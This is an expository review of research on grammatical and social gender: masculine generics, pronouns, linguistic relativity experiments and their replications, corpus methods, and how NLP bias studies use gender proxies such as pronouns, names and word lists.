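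Hybrid nouns matter for anyone who wants to find people's gender in text. Corbett points out that agreement is normally redundant, because it only repeats what the noun already determines, as the feminine ending of "ležala" (lay) does after "kniga" (book). But a feminine verb after "vrač" (doctor) shows that the doctor is a woman. A masculine verb is much weaker evidence, since speakers use it for doctors of either gender. The same ending can therefore mark referential gender in one sentence and only grammatical gender in another.

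### Job titles in unequal pairs

Many languages have separate job titles for women and men, and the two do not always have the same status. French "directeur" and "directrice" (director) are equal in status, but "gendarmette", the feminine of "gendarme" (police officer), can sound belittling. Its ending, "-ette", also turns "maison" (house) into "maisonnette" (little house). English "governor" and "governess" also differ in status, since a governor may run a state and a governess teaches children in a private home.

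Other titles have no counterpart in the other gender. According to Gygax and colleagues' index, French "médecin" (doctor) has no feminine form and "sage-femme" (midwife, literally "wise woman") has no masculine one.

The choice of title in a balanced pair shows little more than the person's gender, but in an unequal pair it may also show respect or the lack of it. A speaker who calls a woman "le gendarme" may know that she is a woman and want to avoid "gendarmette". A masculine title is therefore poor evidence that the speaker took her for a man or misgendered her.

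### Is the masculine generic neutral?

Storme (2026), in *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language*, gives the example "Bienvenue aux étudiants" (welcome to the students). A university can use the masculine plural "étudiants" to welcome only men, but it normally uses it to welcome everybody. This second use is a masculine generic, and linguists disagree about whether the word is then neutral in meaning or still suggests men.

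The case for treating the masculine generic as neutral is strongest in German, where speakers form most feminine titles by adding "-in". Its defenders argue that "Sportlerin" (female athlete) has gender in its meaning, while "Sportler" just means athlete and is masculine only because nouns with this "-er" ending are masculine, including "Bohrer" (drill). In support of this view, "half of the Sportler are women" makes sense, while "half of the Sportlerinnen are men" sounds like a contradiction. French grammars take a similar view, and the standard one, by Grevisse and Goosse, calls the generic masculine neutral.

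"Sportler" can also mean only men, as in "Sportlerinnen und Sportler" (sportswomen and sportsmen). The masculine therefore has at least two uses, and readers have to work out which one the writer intends. Feminist linguists argue that readers usually take it to mean men.

The history also counts somewhat against the neutral view. According to Gygax and colleagues' index, French writers often used pairs such as "les auteurs et autrices" (male and female authors) until the seventeenth century. Grammarians then promoted the masculine because they considered men nobler. German grammars began to describe masculine nouns as generic only at the start of the twentieth century. This doesn't settle what the words mean today, since people can use a word neutrally without knowing or sharing the early grammarians' motives.

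### Experiments on readers and listeners

Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2008 and describe it in their 2009 review. University students read pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence mentioned a group, such as spies coming out of a meeting room. The second mentioned some women or men in the group, for instance that one of the women was angry. The students decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first.

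The researchers used an earlier questionnaire to choose 36 words for groups of people, 12 that people associate with men, 12 with women and 12 in between. The table gives the average share of men that speakers of each language had estimated for these groups.

| Type of group | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male, such as engineers | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Neutral, such as neighbours | 52% | 49% | 52% |
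| Stereotypically female, such as beauticians | 35% | 24% | 30% |

In English, the students' answers followed these stereotypes. They accepted men more often for the male groups, women more often for the female groups, and both equally for the neutral ones. In French and German, where all the nouns were masculine, students accepted men more often for all three types of group. This included the German word for beauticians, "Kosmetiker", although German speakers had estimated that only 11% of beauticians are men. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the French and German students also took longer to accept sentences about women.

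The German grammarian Peter Eisenberg has argued that the male bias found in such tests would not appear in other contexts, because the participants read isolated sentences and cannot tell what the writer intends. Körner, Glim and Rummer (2024), in *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German*, took this into account by telling participants that the form they were about to hear referred to both women and men.

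Körner and colleagues ran their experiment twice, with 253 and 937 German speakers, using spoken sentences about groups with a roughly even gender balance. Each participant heard one of three forms: the masculine "Sportler", the feminine "Sportlerinnen" used for everybody, or a newer form with a glottal stop (a short break in the voice) before "-innen", which speakers use to include people of all genders. The table shows how often participants in the larger experiment accepted the second sentence.

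| Form in the first sentence | Accepted women | Accepted men |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| Feminine | 89.2% | 58.4% |
| With glottal stop | 88.4% | 78.1% |

The masculine form still favoured men by about nine percentage points, although the participants knew that it included women. In the smaller experiment the gap was about six points. The bias did not depend on the participants' gender or, for the masculine form, on their opinion of gender-inclusive language. However, their response times showed no reliable male bias. The feminine form was much more one-sided than the masculine, and the glottal stop favoured women about as much as the masculine favoured men.

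In 2001 Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 people to name celebrities and varied the wording of the request. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), the largest replication in this field, repeated the experiment with 2,697 German speakers. The main comparison used 1,479 people who had each named 12 singers, athletes, politicians and television hosts.

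People who read the masculine form ("Politiker") named 2.5 women on average, those who read both forms ("Politikerinnen und Politiker") named 3.6, and those who read the short form ("PolitikerInnen") named 5.5. The masculine differed from the two alternatives combined by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect that exceeds the 0.59 of the original study. The result for "PolitikerInnen" may be inflated, since only the capital I distinguishes it from the ordinary feminine plural, and some people may have thought they were supposed to name women.

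Brohmer and colleagues also tested a wording without any gendered noun, such as "three persons in the domain of politics". Participants named more women in response to this wording than to the masculine, but fewer than in response to any of the inclusive forms. The masculine noun therefore explains only part of the shortage of women on these lists. Participants also thought men were more present than women in the media in every category except singers, and those who perceived more women in a category named more of them.

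Studies with other tasks have found similar effects. *In German all professors are male* (2022) lists several, including one in which people gave the characters in a story male names more often after reading masculine generics. Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp (2023), in *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, asked French readers to estimate the share of women at a professional gathering. Readers gave higher estimates after two inclusive forms than after the masculine. For stereotypically male professions, though, the inclusive forms led readers to imagine more women than people normally expect there, so these forms can also introduce a distortion. *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* covers 38 studies and concludes that inclusive forms generally bring women and non-binary people to mind more, without making texts significantly harder to understand.

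### What the experiments leave open

The experiments are good evidence that masculine plurals make many readers think of men more readily than of women, but weaker evidence about what the masculine means. If "Sportler" meant only men, Körner and colleagues' participants should have rejected most sentences about women, but they accepted 78% of them. This figure needs caution because participants also accepted men after "Sportlerinnen" 58% of the time, and hardly anyone thinks the feminine is neutral in ordinary German. The instructions probably account for many of these answers.

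If the masculine is completely neutral, on the other hand, something else must explain why listeners preferred men. Stereotypes can't be the reason, because the groups were balanced. Habit is a plausible explanation, since people often hear "Sportler" used only for men and so think of men first even when the speaker means everyone. A defender of the neutral view could accept this and still say that the bias comes from how people use the word, not from its meaning. Acceptance rates and lists of celebrities can't show which description is right.

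Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the generic rule is easy to learn but hard to apply while reading. One reason may be that readers picture people with a gender whether they need to or not. In *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages*, Gygax et al. (2021) report that readers include gender in their mental picture of a text's characters. Readers may therefore not take a word as neutral even when grammar books define it that way.

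All the nouns in the main experiments above were plural, so the results may not hold for singular nouns, such as "der Arzt" (the doctor), which often refer to one particular person.

### "He", "they" and newer pronouns

English also had a masculine generic, the pronoun "he". Janet Hyde tested it in 1984 by asking Americans to write a story about a character whom the instructions called "he" in a supposedly neutral sense. Of the college students, 84% knew that "he" can be neutral, but this evidently did little to change whom they imagined, since only 21% of their stories were about a female character. Among elementary school children the figure was 7%.

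The main alternative is "they", which many writers now prefer. Cao and Daumé III adopt the linguist Kirby Conrod's distinctions among several uses of it. The table gives an example of each use.

| What "they" refers to | Example |
|---|---|
| several things | The boxes fell, and they broke. |
| several people | The children are friendly, and they are happy. |
| each member of a group | Every student loves their grade. |
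| someone unspecified | A student forgot their backpack. |
| a particular person of unknown gender | The caller hung up before giving their name. |
| a particular non-binary person | Parker saw themself in the mirror. |

Only the last use ascribes a gender to someone. In the others, "they" leaves gender unspecified or is unrelated to it. A reader who sees "they" used for a particular person can't tell from the pronoun alone whether the writer doesn't know the person's gender or knows that the person is non-binary. "They" also takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person, as in "Parker is here, and they are hungry".

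English speakers have used "they" for a person of unknown gender since the late 1300s, according to Merriam-Webster. Nineteenth-century grammarians campaigned against it in favour of "he". The use of "they" for non-binary people dates back to at least the 1950s. Newspapers were slow to allow singular "they". The Washington Post added it to its style guide in late 2015, and the Associated Press followed in early 2017.

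A long history doesn't make all these uses equally acceptable to speakers. Prasad and Morris found in 2020 that acceptance of singular "they" was still relatively low, although its use had increased. Conrod had found in 2018 that acceptance depends on the context. Acceptance may have risen since these studies.

Some people use newer pronouns, such as "ze/hir" or "xey/xem", instead of "he", "she" or "they". Linguists call these neopronouns, and some have been in use since at least the 1970s. They work like the older pronouns, so "xem" takes the place of "him" or "her". Cao and Daumé III use several of them in their article, for example when they discuss a web search for a person and the pages "about xem".

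A person's pronouns can also vary with time and setting. Some people's experience of their gender changes from day to day, and their pronouns may change with it. Others may go by "she" among friends and "he" at work because they haven't told their colleagues that they are transgender. Two texts can therefore use different pronouns for the same person without either writer making a mistake. The historian Susan Stryker, whom Cao and Daumé III quote, suggests understanding gender identity through how people feel when others use a certain pronoun for them.

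### Social gender without grammatical gender

People have expectations about women and men even without grammatical gender. In the English part of the 2008 experiment, the students' answers followed stereotypes although the nouns for the groups had no grammatical gender.

The stereotypes are also very similar across languages. English and German speakers both estimated that 78% of engineers are men, and French speakers estimated 74%. The German and French words for engineers are masculine and the English word isn't, so grammar is unlikely to be the main source of this expectation. Estimates for beauticians differed more, at 29% men in English, 18% in French and 11% in German, but speakers of all three languages expected mostly women.

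In Norwegian, most job titles that once had a feminine form now use the old masculine form for everybody. Gabriel and Gygax repeated the experiment in Norwegian in 2008. The answers followed stereotypes where there were any, as in English, but students still favoured men for neutral groups. Gabriel and Gygax call this an "aftertaste" of the old system, although all the participants were born after the reform. People may also think of men by default for other reasons.

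English and Norwegian have separate pronouns for "he" and "she", and experience with these pronouns could affect what speakers expect. Turkish and Finnish don't, but their speakers can still specify gender. A Turkish speaker can use "erkek" (man or male) or "kız" (girl), much as an English speaker can say "male nurse". The English phrase also reflects social gender. Speakers say "male nurse" far more readily than "female nurse" because most listeners already assume that a nurse is a woman, even without a feminine noun or pronoun.

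## Whether the gender of nouns for things affects their meaning

The noun for "bridge" is feminine in German ("die Brücke") and masculine in Spanish ("el puente"). Bridges have no sex, so a researcher measuring gender bias in German or Spanish text could treat the gender of such nouns as noise and try to remove it. But if German speakers think of bridges as more feminine because the noun is feminine, this would also remove a real association and make the measurement worse.

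Linguistic relativity, also called the Whorfian hypothesis after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, is the idea that a language influences how its speakers think. Hardly any researchers still believe that language completely determines thought. Grammatical gender has become a popular way to test weaker versions of the hypothesis, because different languages often give the same object different genders, and nothing about the object seems to explain why.

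### The bridge and the key

Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips describe the best-known experiment in a 2003 book chapter. They chose 24 objects whose names have opposite genders in Spanish and German, and asked native speakers of each language to write the first three adjectives that came to mind for each object. The whole experiment was in English, so participants saw no gendered articles or endings. English speakers who did not know the experiment's purpose then rated each adjective as describing a masculine or a feminine property.

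Both groups gave more masculine adjectives for objects whose names are masculine in their own language. The table gives the chapter's two examples.

| Object | German speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| key (masculine in German, feminine in Spanish) | hard, heavy, jagged, metal, serrated, useful | golden, intricate, little, lovely, shiny, tiny |
| bridge (feminine in German, masculine in Spanish) | beautiful, elegant, fragile, peaceful, pretty, slender | big, dangerous, long, strong, sturdy, towering |

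This difference could come from culture rather than grammar. Fairy tales may portray an object as a woman if its name is feminine, and German bridges might even look different from Spanish ones. To exclude such explanations, Boroditsky and colleagues taught English speakers part of an invented language, Gumbuzi, in which nouns take either "sou" or "oos". One word went with all the women and girls and some objects, and the other with all the men and boys and other objects. Participants who learned that a violin belongs with the women called a picture of one "beautiful", "curvy" and "delicate". Those who learned that it belongs with the men called it "noisy", "difficult" and "piercing", but also "slender" and "voluptuous".

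No answer is wrong in these tasks, so participants may have decided to follow the grammar. Boroditsky and Schmidt (2000), in *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics*, had tried to avoid this problem with a memory test. They taught 25 Spanish and 16 German speakers human names for 24 objects, such as "Patrick" for an apple. After a five-minute distraction, participants had to remember whether each object's name was a man's or a woman's. They did better when the name matched the gender of the noun in their native language, even though this test was also in English. The word for "apple" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, so "Patrick" should be easier for German speakers and "Patricia" for Spanish speakers.

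The memory test is better evidence than the adjectives because following the grammar doesn't help participants give the right answer. But participants who had forgotten a name may still have guessed from the noun's gender, and 41 people is a small sample.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The adjective experiment is widely cited, but it was never published in full, and the 2003 chapter omits the number of participants. Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried to repeat it with a word association task like the original and a test of whether seeing a noun helps people recognise an adjective as a real word. If "bridge" brings feminine qualities to mind for German speakers, they should recognise a word such as "elegant" faster after seeing that noun.

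Neither attempt reproduced the original result, which Mickan and colleagues concluded was either a fluke or due to some undocumented detail of the procedure. They ruled out only an effect strong enough to appear in this kind of indirect test, so grammatical gender may still have a weaker effect on how people think of objects.

Larger studies have also failed to find the effect in adjectives. Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2019), in *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity*, mention one by Landor with about 600 speakers of gendered languages. Semenuks, Phillips, Boroditsky and others found an effect in 2017, but only after leaving out each participant's first adjective and counting the second and third. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the first adjective may be the most faithful description, and that people then used grammatical gender to think of more.

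In 1993 Toshi Konishi used a measure less obviously connected with gender, asking German and Spanish speakers to rate nouns for "potency", roughly size and strength, which people associate with men. Both groups gave slightly higher ratings to nouns that were masculine in their own language. Mahajan and Durgin (2025), in *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects*, repeated this, but published their plan of analysis before collecting data and used a computer program to pick the nouns, so that they couldn't favour nouns likely to show the effect. The program went through the 4,000 most common English nouns and kept those whose translations have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The researchers then removed a few by hand, which left 82.

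In their final sample of 99 Spanish and 95 German speakers, who rated the English words on scales such as weak to strong and fragile to sturdy, Mahajan and Durgin found no effect of grammatical gender. They again found none in a second study, which was in Spanish and German and closer to Konishi's original. By comparing how well the data fitted each possibility, they found strong evidence that there was no effect, rather than merely failing to detect one.

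In 2022, Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated a picture experiment by Phillips and Boroditsky, who had reported that Spanish and German speakers judged an object more similar to a woman if its name was feminine in their language, and more similar to a man if it was masculine. With larger samples, Elpers and colleagues found little sign of this. They did find an effect in English speakers who had learned the words "sou" and "oos" from Gumbuzi, an invented language, but some participants said they had worked out what the researchers wanted. So although the Gumbuzi results replicated, they are weak evidence about real languages.

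### Why the task matters so much

Samuel and colleagues reviewed 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants. They classified each result as support for linguistic relativity, mixed support or no support, and gave more weight to results from larger samples. Overall, 32% of the data supported relativity, 24% gave mixed support and 43% gave none, but results differed greatly between tasks. In the table, people who took part in several conditions count more than once.

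| What participants did | Number in sample | Support | Mixed | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gave an object a man's or a woman's voice | 2,020 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| gave an object a sex or a human name | 898 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| judged how similar objects are to women and men | 240 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| remembered human names for objects | 114 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| described objects or rated their properties | 2,689 | 3% | 23% | 75% |

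Most of the support comes from the tasks in the top two rows, which ask people directly whether a thing is male or female. Without those tasks, support falls to 11% of the data. An Italian speaker asked whether a bed sounds like a man or a woman has little basis for choosing, and may remember that "letto" (bed) is masculine. This doesn't mean that they think of beds as masculine at other times.

Samuel and colleagues add that the names "masculine" and "feminine" may be part of why speakers associate things with men or women. Spanish speakers could call their two genders "x" and "y" and still say "la mesa" (the table). People who learned the usual names at school may have a real association between "la mesa" and women, but one that comes from the name rather than from using the grammar. In the same way, English speakers might find 3, 5 and 7 stranger than 2, 4 and 6 because they call them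 "odd" numbers.

The review also found more support in studies of animals than in studies of things. In *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, Brand, Preininger and colleagues also say that the evidence depends on the task and on which nouns researchers choose. If gender had a general effect on concepts, it should apply to animals and things alike, so a stronger effect for animals makes more sense if grammar mainly helps people choose a sex for something that can have one.

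Grammatical gender seems to guide people when they imagine a thing as a person. In an early Russian study, participants asked to personify the days of the week made Monday, Tuesday and Thursday male and Wednesday, Friday and Saturday female, matching the gender of the nouns, but couldn't explain why. Segel and Boroditsky found in 2011 that 78% of personifications in European art matched the gender of the noun in the artist's language. Grammar may therefore be why a text presents death or justice as a woman. This effect on personification is much narrower than an effect on how people see objects such as bridges.

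The review counts results but does not estimate effect sizes. A single study with more than 1,000 participants makes up much of the bottom row, though removing it would raise support there only to 4%. Fatemi, in *The influence of grammatical gender on the conceptualization of the world*, found that research on the question concentrates on German and English and often leaves out neuter nouns.

### Scarves, shoes and Spanish speakers

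One of the largest recent studies did find an effect. Zunino, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *Dresses and ties*, asked 550 Spanish speakers (207 in Argentina, 121 in Chile and 222 in Spain) about 90 nouns for objects. They considered 30 of the objects stereotypically male, such as a hammer, 30 stereotypically female, such as a bracelet, and 30 neutral, such as a pencil. Half of the nouns were masculine and half feminine, and the gender of some went against the stereotype, such as "vestido" (dress), which is masculine, and "corbata" (tie), which is feminine.

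Participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely each noun was linked to women in one version of the questionnaire, and to men in the other. For objects with a stereotype, the stereotype affected ratings far more than grammatical gender did, so people linked dresses to women although the noun is masculine. For neutral objects, feminine nouns such as "bufanda" (scarf) scored higher for women and lower for men. Masculine nouns such as "zapato" (shoe) got middling scores in both versions.

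In Spain, both masculine and feminine nouns affected the ratings of neutral objects, while in Argentina and Chile only feminine nouns clearly did. Zunino and colleagues connect this with differences in how the three communities use gender in job titles. However, they had expected only that the countries might differ, not how, so this explanation needs a separate test.

The study asked people directly about women and men, and most of the earlier evidence for an effect came from tasks of that kind. A more serious problem is that the feminine and masculine nouns name different objects. If people associate scarves with women more than they do shoes, the cause could be the noun's gender or the scarves themselves. The bridge experiment avoided this problem by using the same objects in two languages that give their nouns opposite genders, and a similar comparison with German speakers would help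 here.

English speakers would be a useful comparison too. Locklear and Parker (2025), in *Cognitive effects of grammatical gender in L2 acquisition of Spanish*, asked American students to choose adjectives for nouns. Some of the students had learned Spanish and others spoke only English. For two groups of nouns, the students who spoke only English chose adjectives that matched the Spanish gender more often than the learners did, which can't have been an effect of Spanish grammar. A possible reason, based on earlier research, is that English speakers tend to see natural things as feminine and manufactured things as masculine, which will sometimes match Spanish gender by chance.

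### Nouns and adjectives in large bodies of text

Besides running experiments, researchers can look for an effect by counting the adjectives that describe a noun in millions of sentences. If Germans think of bridges as elegant, they should write about elegant bridges more often than Spaniards do. Researchers first have to remove the effect of grammatical agreement, since Spanish uses "hermosa" (beautiful) with feminine nouns and "hermoso" with masculine ones. Lemmatization does this by replacing each word with its dictionary form, so that both count as the same adjective.

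Even after lemmatization, a link between the gender of nouns and the adjectives used with them does not necessarily mean that gender affects writers' choice of words. Nouns with similar meanings may share a gender for historical reasons or because of the language's rules for assigning gender, and writers describe similar things with similar adjectives.

There is some evidence that the gender of nouns for things is connected to their meaning. Boroditsky and Schmidt compared the genders of 50 animal names and 85 names for manufactured things in Spanish and German. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.39 for animals but only 0.10 for things, which is not reliably different from zero. They also asked 15 English speakers to call each item masculine or feminine, and the answers agreed with Spanish and German gender for animals but not for things. According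 to Zunino and colleagues, however, studies of much more text by Williams and colleagues in 2019 and 2021 found a consistent association between the genders of nouns for objects and their meanings. A comparison of 85 nouns in two languages could easily miss such an association if it is weak.

Such an association can mislead. Suppose a language has 100 nouns for jewellery, of which 80 are feminine and 20 masculine, and 100 nouns for tools, of which 20 are feminine and 80 masculine. Whatever the noun's gender, writers use the adjective "delicate" in 40% of descriptions of jewellery and 10% of descriptions of tools.

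| Share of descriptions with "delicate" | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Jewellery | 40% | 40% |
| Tools | 10% | 10% |
| All nouns | 34% | 16% |

The bottom row suggests that feminine nouns attract the word "delicate", but the rows above it show that gender makes no difference. The gap arises only because most of the feminine nouns are for jewellery. In general, if a is an adjective, g a gender and m a meaning, then

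p(a | g) = Σₘ p(a | g, m) · p(m | g)

Here p(a | g) is the probability of the adjective given the gender, and the sum runs over all meanings. Gender can affect the result through p(a | g, m), which would be an influence on word choice, or through p(m | g), which only reflects what kinds of things have nouns of that gender. To isolate the influence on word choice, a researcher can give both genders the same mix of meanings by replacing p(m | g) with p(m):

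Σₘ p(a | g, m) · p(m)

In the example, half of all the nouns are for jewellery, so this comes to 25% for both genders, and the apparent effect disappears.

In *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023) built a statistical model of how a noun's gender, its meaning and the choice of adjective affect one another in real languages. As in earlier studies, they found a significant link between the gender of nouns for things and the adjectives writers use with them. When they held the noun's meaning fixed, the link was close to zero and no longer significant.

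This is probably the best evidence against the idea that gender changes how people write about objects, but its strength depends on what counts as meaning. If a feminine noun has led Germans to think of bridges as elegant, elegance may have become part of what "Brücke" means to them. A measure of meaning that included that elegance would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. The result counts against relativity only to the extent that the measure captures what a bridge is and leaves out how speakers of one language feel about bridges.

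### When language models describe objects

Inspired by the bridge experiment, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) had language models describe nouns with adjectives in gendered languages. They then trained a second program to predict each noun's gender from the adjectives alone, and its predictions were mostly right. Xiao and Li (2026) summarise the study in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*.

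Xiao and Li take this as strong confirmation that words for things pick up other associations from the texts they appear in. Some are cultural. In Spanish literature, for example, writers associate the feminine "luna" (moon) with softness and the masculine "sol" (sun) with strength. Others come from the topics of the texts or from words that happen to appear together.

Being able to predict a noun's gender from the adjectives used with it doesn't show that gender affected the choice of adjectives. In the invented language above, a program that predicted "feminine" whenever the adjective was "delicate" would be right 68% of the time, even though gender has no effect on which adjectives people choose. The program would only have learned that delicate things are usually jewellery and that nouns for jewellery are usually feminine. If the adjectives kept their gender endings, it could do even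 better by detecting grammatical agreement.

A stronger test would follow the bridge experiment more closely and compare descriptions of the same object in languages where its noun has opposite genders. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since a model might be repeating a contrast from German and Spanish literature. The difference would then be evidence of how people have written about bridges, but not necessarily of how they think of a bridge when they see one.

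### Gender languages and women's employment

Jakiela and Ozier (2019), in *Gendered Language*, looked for a much larger effect, on whether women take part in the economy. They classified 4,346 languages, spoken natively by more than 99% of the world's population. They counted a language as a "gender language" only if it sorts at least some nouns for things into masculine and feminine. Spanish and German qualify, but English, Finnish and Swahili don't.

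In countries where more people speak gender languages, a smaller share of women tends to be in the labour force (working or looking for work). In Jakiela and Ozier's preferred analysis, grammatical gender is associated with a participation rate 12 percentage points lower for women and a gap between men and women almost 15 points wider. If grammar were the cause, it would be keeping about 125 million women out of the labour force. Women and men who speak these languages also express more support for traditional gender roles in surveys.

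The main objection is that countries and languages are not independent cases. Spanish has the same genders in Mexico, Peru and Argentina because all three got the language from Spain, along with a religion and much of their law. Counting them as three separate cases makes the link look more certain than it is, and anything else they share could also be the real cause. Neighbouring countries raise the same problem even when their languages are unrelated, because customs and institutions spread across borders.

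Jakiela and Ozier tested how much the relationships between languages matter to the link between grammatical gender and women's employment. They divided the languages into 203 groups of related languages, in which either all the languages have gender or none do, and then reassigned gender at random among the groups 10,000 times. The random assignments seldom produced a link as strong as the real one. This test handles the problem of related languages well, but it doesn't fully deal with neighbouring ones, because it treats unrelated languages as separate cases even if their speakers have lived side by side for centuries.

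Jakiela and Ozier also compared women within the same country, using surveys from India and from Kenya, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda. Women whose native language has grammatical gender had less education and were less likely to be in the labour force than other women, even after adjustment for religion. National laws and economies can't explain these gaps, but communities with different languages may also differ in where they live, how they farm and when their daughters marry. For the comparison between countries, Jakiela and Ozier estimate that unmeasured differences would have to be 1.44 times as closely tied to grammatical gender as the measured ones to explain away the result for women's employment, which makes such an explanation less likely but still possible.

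It is also unclear how the gender of a noun like "bridge" would affect whether women work. Jakiela and Ozier cite experiments by Boroditsky and colleagues as evidence that grammatical gender affects subconscious thought, but later research has cast doubt on the adjective experiment. They also cite a study by Pérez and Tavits, who found that Estonian-Russian bilinguals express more support for gender equality when interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender. This evidence is stronger because everyone in the study knew both languages. But each language may also remind people of a community with its own views about women, and the interviews can't distinguish that effect from the effect of the nouns' gender.

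## What NLP papers count as gender

About half of the papers on gender bias in NLP do not clearly define gender. Their authors still have to count something as evidence of it, such as a pronoun, a word like "mother" or a person's first name. Several research groups have read many of these papers to find out what the authors count as evidence and what they assume.

### Surveys of the research

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers. In mid-2020 they took 126 from the bibliographies of two earlier works, choosing those in which gender was the main subject or a running example. In September 2021 they searched three databases for papers from 2020 and 2021, found 85 that met their criteria, and picked 50 at random. They recorded how each paper's authors understood gender, what those authors used as evidence of it, and how those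 authors measured bias.

| What the paper does | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| considers only women and men | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| never clearly defines gender, though its method shows what the authors assume | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| neither defines gender nor shows what the authors assume | 7 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| claims a fundamental difference between women and men | 12 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
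| includes more than two genders in theory and method | 1 (1%) | 4 (8%) |

A smaller share of papers used only two genders in the second round, but almost the same share never clearly defined gender. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers found the papers, since they used other people's bibliographies for the first round and a keyword search for the second. Over both rounds, 159 of the 176 papers (90%) used only two genders. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) mistakenly gives the first round's share, over 93%, as the figure for all 176.

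To see whether researchers confuse different kinds of gender, Cao and Daumé III took a random sample of 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research. Of these, 27 dealt with both gender in language (grammatical gender or gendered pronouns) and social gender, and only three of the 27 explicitly distinguished the two. The other 24 may still have reached correct conclusions, because a study can use a sound method without explaining the distinction. Two thirds of the 27 were about coreference, so the figure may not hold for NLP in general.

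Of the papers in the sample that dealt with social gender and were clear enough to judge, 78 out of 84 assumed that there are two genders, and 70 out of 74 assumed that a person's gender never changes. Researchers usually made the second assumption without saying so, for example by looking up names in a list or by taking someone's old social media posts as evidence of their gender today. Only two of 56 papers allowed for neopronouns or for "they" as the pronoun of a particular person. Cao and Daumé III count two of Daumé's own earlier papers among those in the sample with strong binary assumptions.

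The largest survey, by Stańczak and Augenstein, covers 304 papers available before June 2021. They concluded that most research treats gender as binary and named three other problems: most studies cover only English or a few other languages with plenty of data, developers seldom test new models for bias before publishing them, and researchers use narrow definitions of bias without common baselines.

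A newer count suggests that using only two gender categories is still standard. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years on any kind of social bias in AI systems. Of the 151 that covered gender, 138 (91%) considered only two genders, and 114 of those 138 mentioned this as a limitation. In the 2022 survey, only about a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary while using a binary method. Researchers therefore seem to acknowledge the problem more often than before, but their methods have changed less. The comparison is rough, though, because the ten years overlap with the older surveys and the two teams chose their papers differently.

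In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 86 papers in the ACL Anthology that deal specifically with LGBTQIA+ people, about 30% of them on pronouns. They left out papers that consider only women and men, so their survey doesn't measure how common such papers are. The 2022 survey remains the most detailed count of the proxies researchers use for gender.

### Pronouns, photographs and word pairs

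A proxy is something observable that a study uses in place of a person's gender. The table lists the main proxies that Devinney and colleagues counted. Some papers used more than one.

| Proxy | First round | Second round | What researchers observe | What they usually want to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pronouns | 34 | 18 | referential gender | gender identity or social gender |
| word lists | 31 | 15 | lexical gender | social gender |
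| word pairs | 26 | 9 | lexical gender | social gender |
| first names | 21 | 8 | naming customs | gender identity or social gender |
| grammatical gender | 6 | 4 | grammatical gender | referential or social gender |
| photographs, judged by people | 3 | 1 | appearance | gender identity |
| photographs, judged by software | 3 | 0 | appearance | gender identity |

**Pronouns** are among the better proxies for gender in English, according to Devinney and colleagues, especially if researchers count more than "he" and "she". But a pronoun doesn't establish a person's gender identity. Cao and Daumé III listed 104 non-binary people from Wikipedia, of whom 22 go only by "she" and 14 only by "he". A study that inferred gender from these pronouns would count about a third of the group as women or men. Some papers in the 2022 survey also drew conclusions about bodies from pronouns, calling "he gave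 birth" meaningless or biologically inaccurate, although some transgender men give birth.

**Photographs** show how someone looks to others, which may not match their identity. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of American computer science departments, people who judged scholars by their appearance recognised only three of 15 non-binary scholars as non-binary. Many profile photographs don't show the account holder's face. Commercial software for judging gender also makes more errors on dark-skinned women.

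Few of the papers used grammatical gender as a proxy because most were about English. A program that counted feminine forms in Spanish to find references to women would miscount "la víctima", which is feminine even when the victim is a man. The same problem affects bias tests on word embeddings in languages with grammatical gender.

**Word pairs** such as "man" and "woman" are assumed to differ only in gender, so any other difference in how a program treats them is counted as bias. This assumption fails for "bachelor" and "spinster", because "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is also the name of a degree. A program may link "bachelor" more closely than "spinster" to universities without having learned anything about men's and women's education.

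**Word lists** group words by gender without matching them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues' list, which several studies use, is meant to contain words with gender in their definition, but it includes "uterus", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". These words are about bodies, and a text about ovarian cancer may be about a transgender man. Even a word that clearly has lexical gender implies less about bodies than it may seem to. Devinney (2025) points out in *Power(ful) Associations* that a mother is by definition a feminine parent, but not necessarily the one who was pregnant, for instance if the child is adopted.

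### Finding words with lexical gender

Researchers usually write their word lists by hand, with anywhere from two to about 120 words. The lists can go out of date, and an analysis misses every word that isn't on its list. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, tried to solve these problems with dictionaries, whose definitions often mention gender. Merriam-Webster, for example, defines "nun" as a woman belonging to a religious order.

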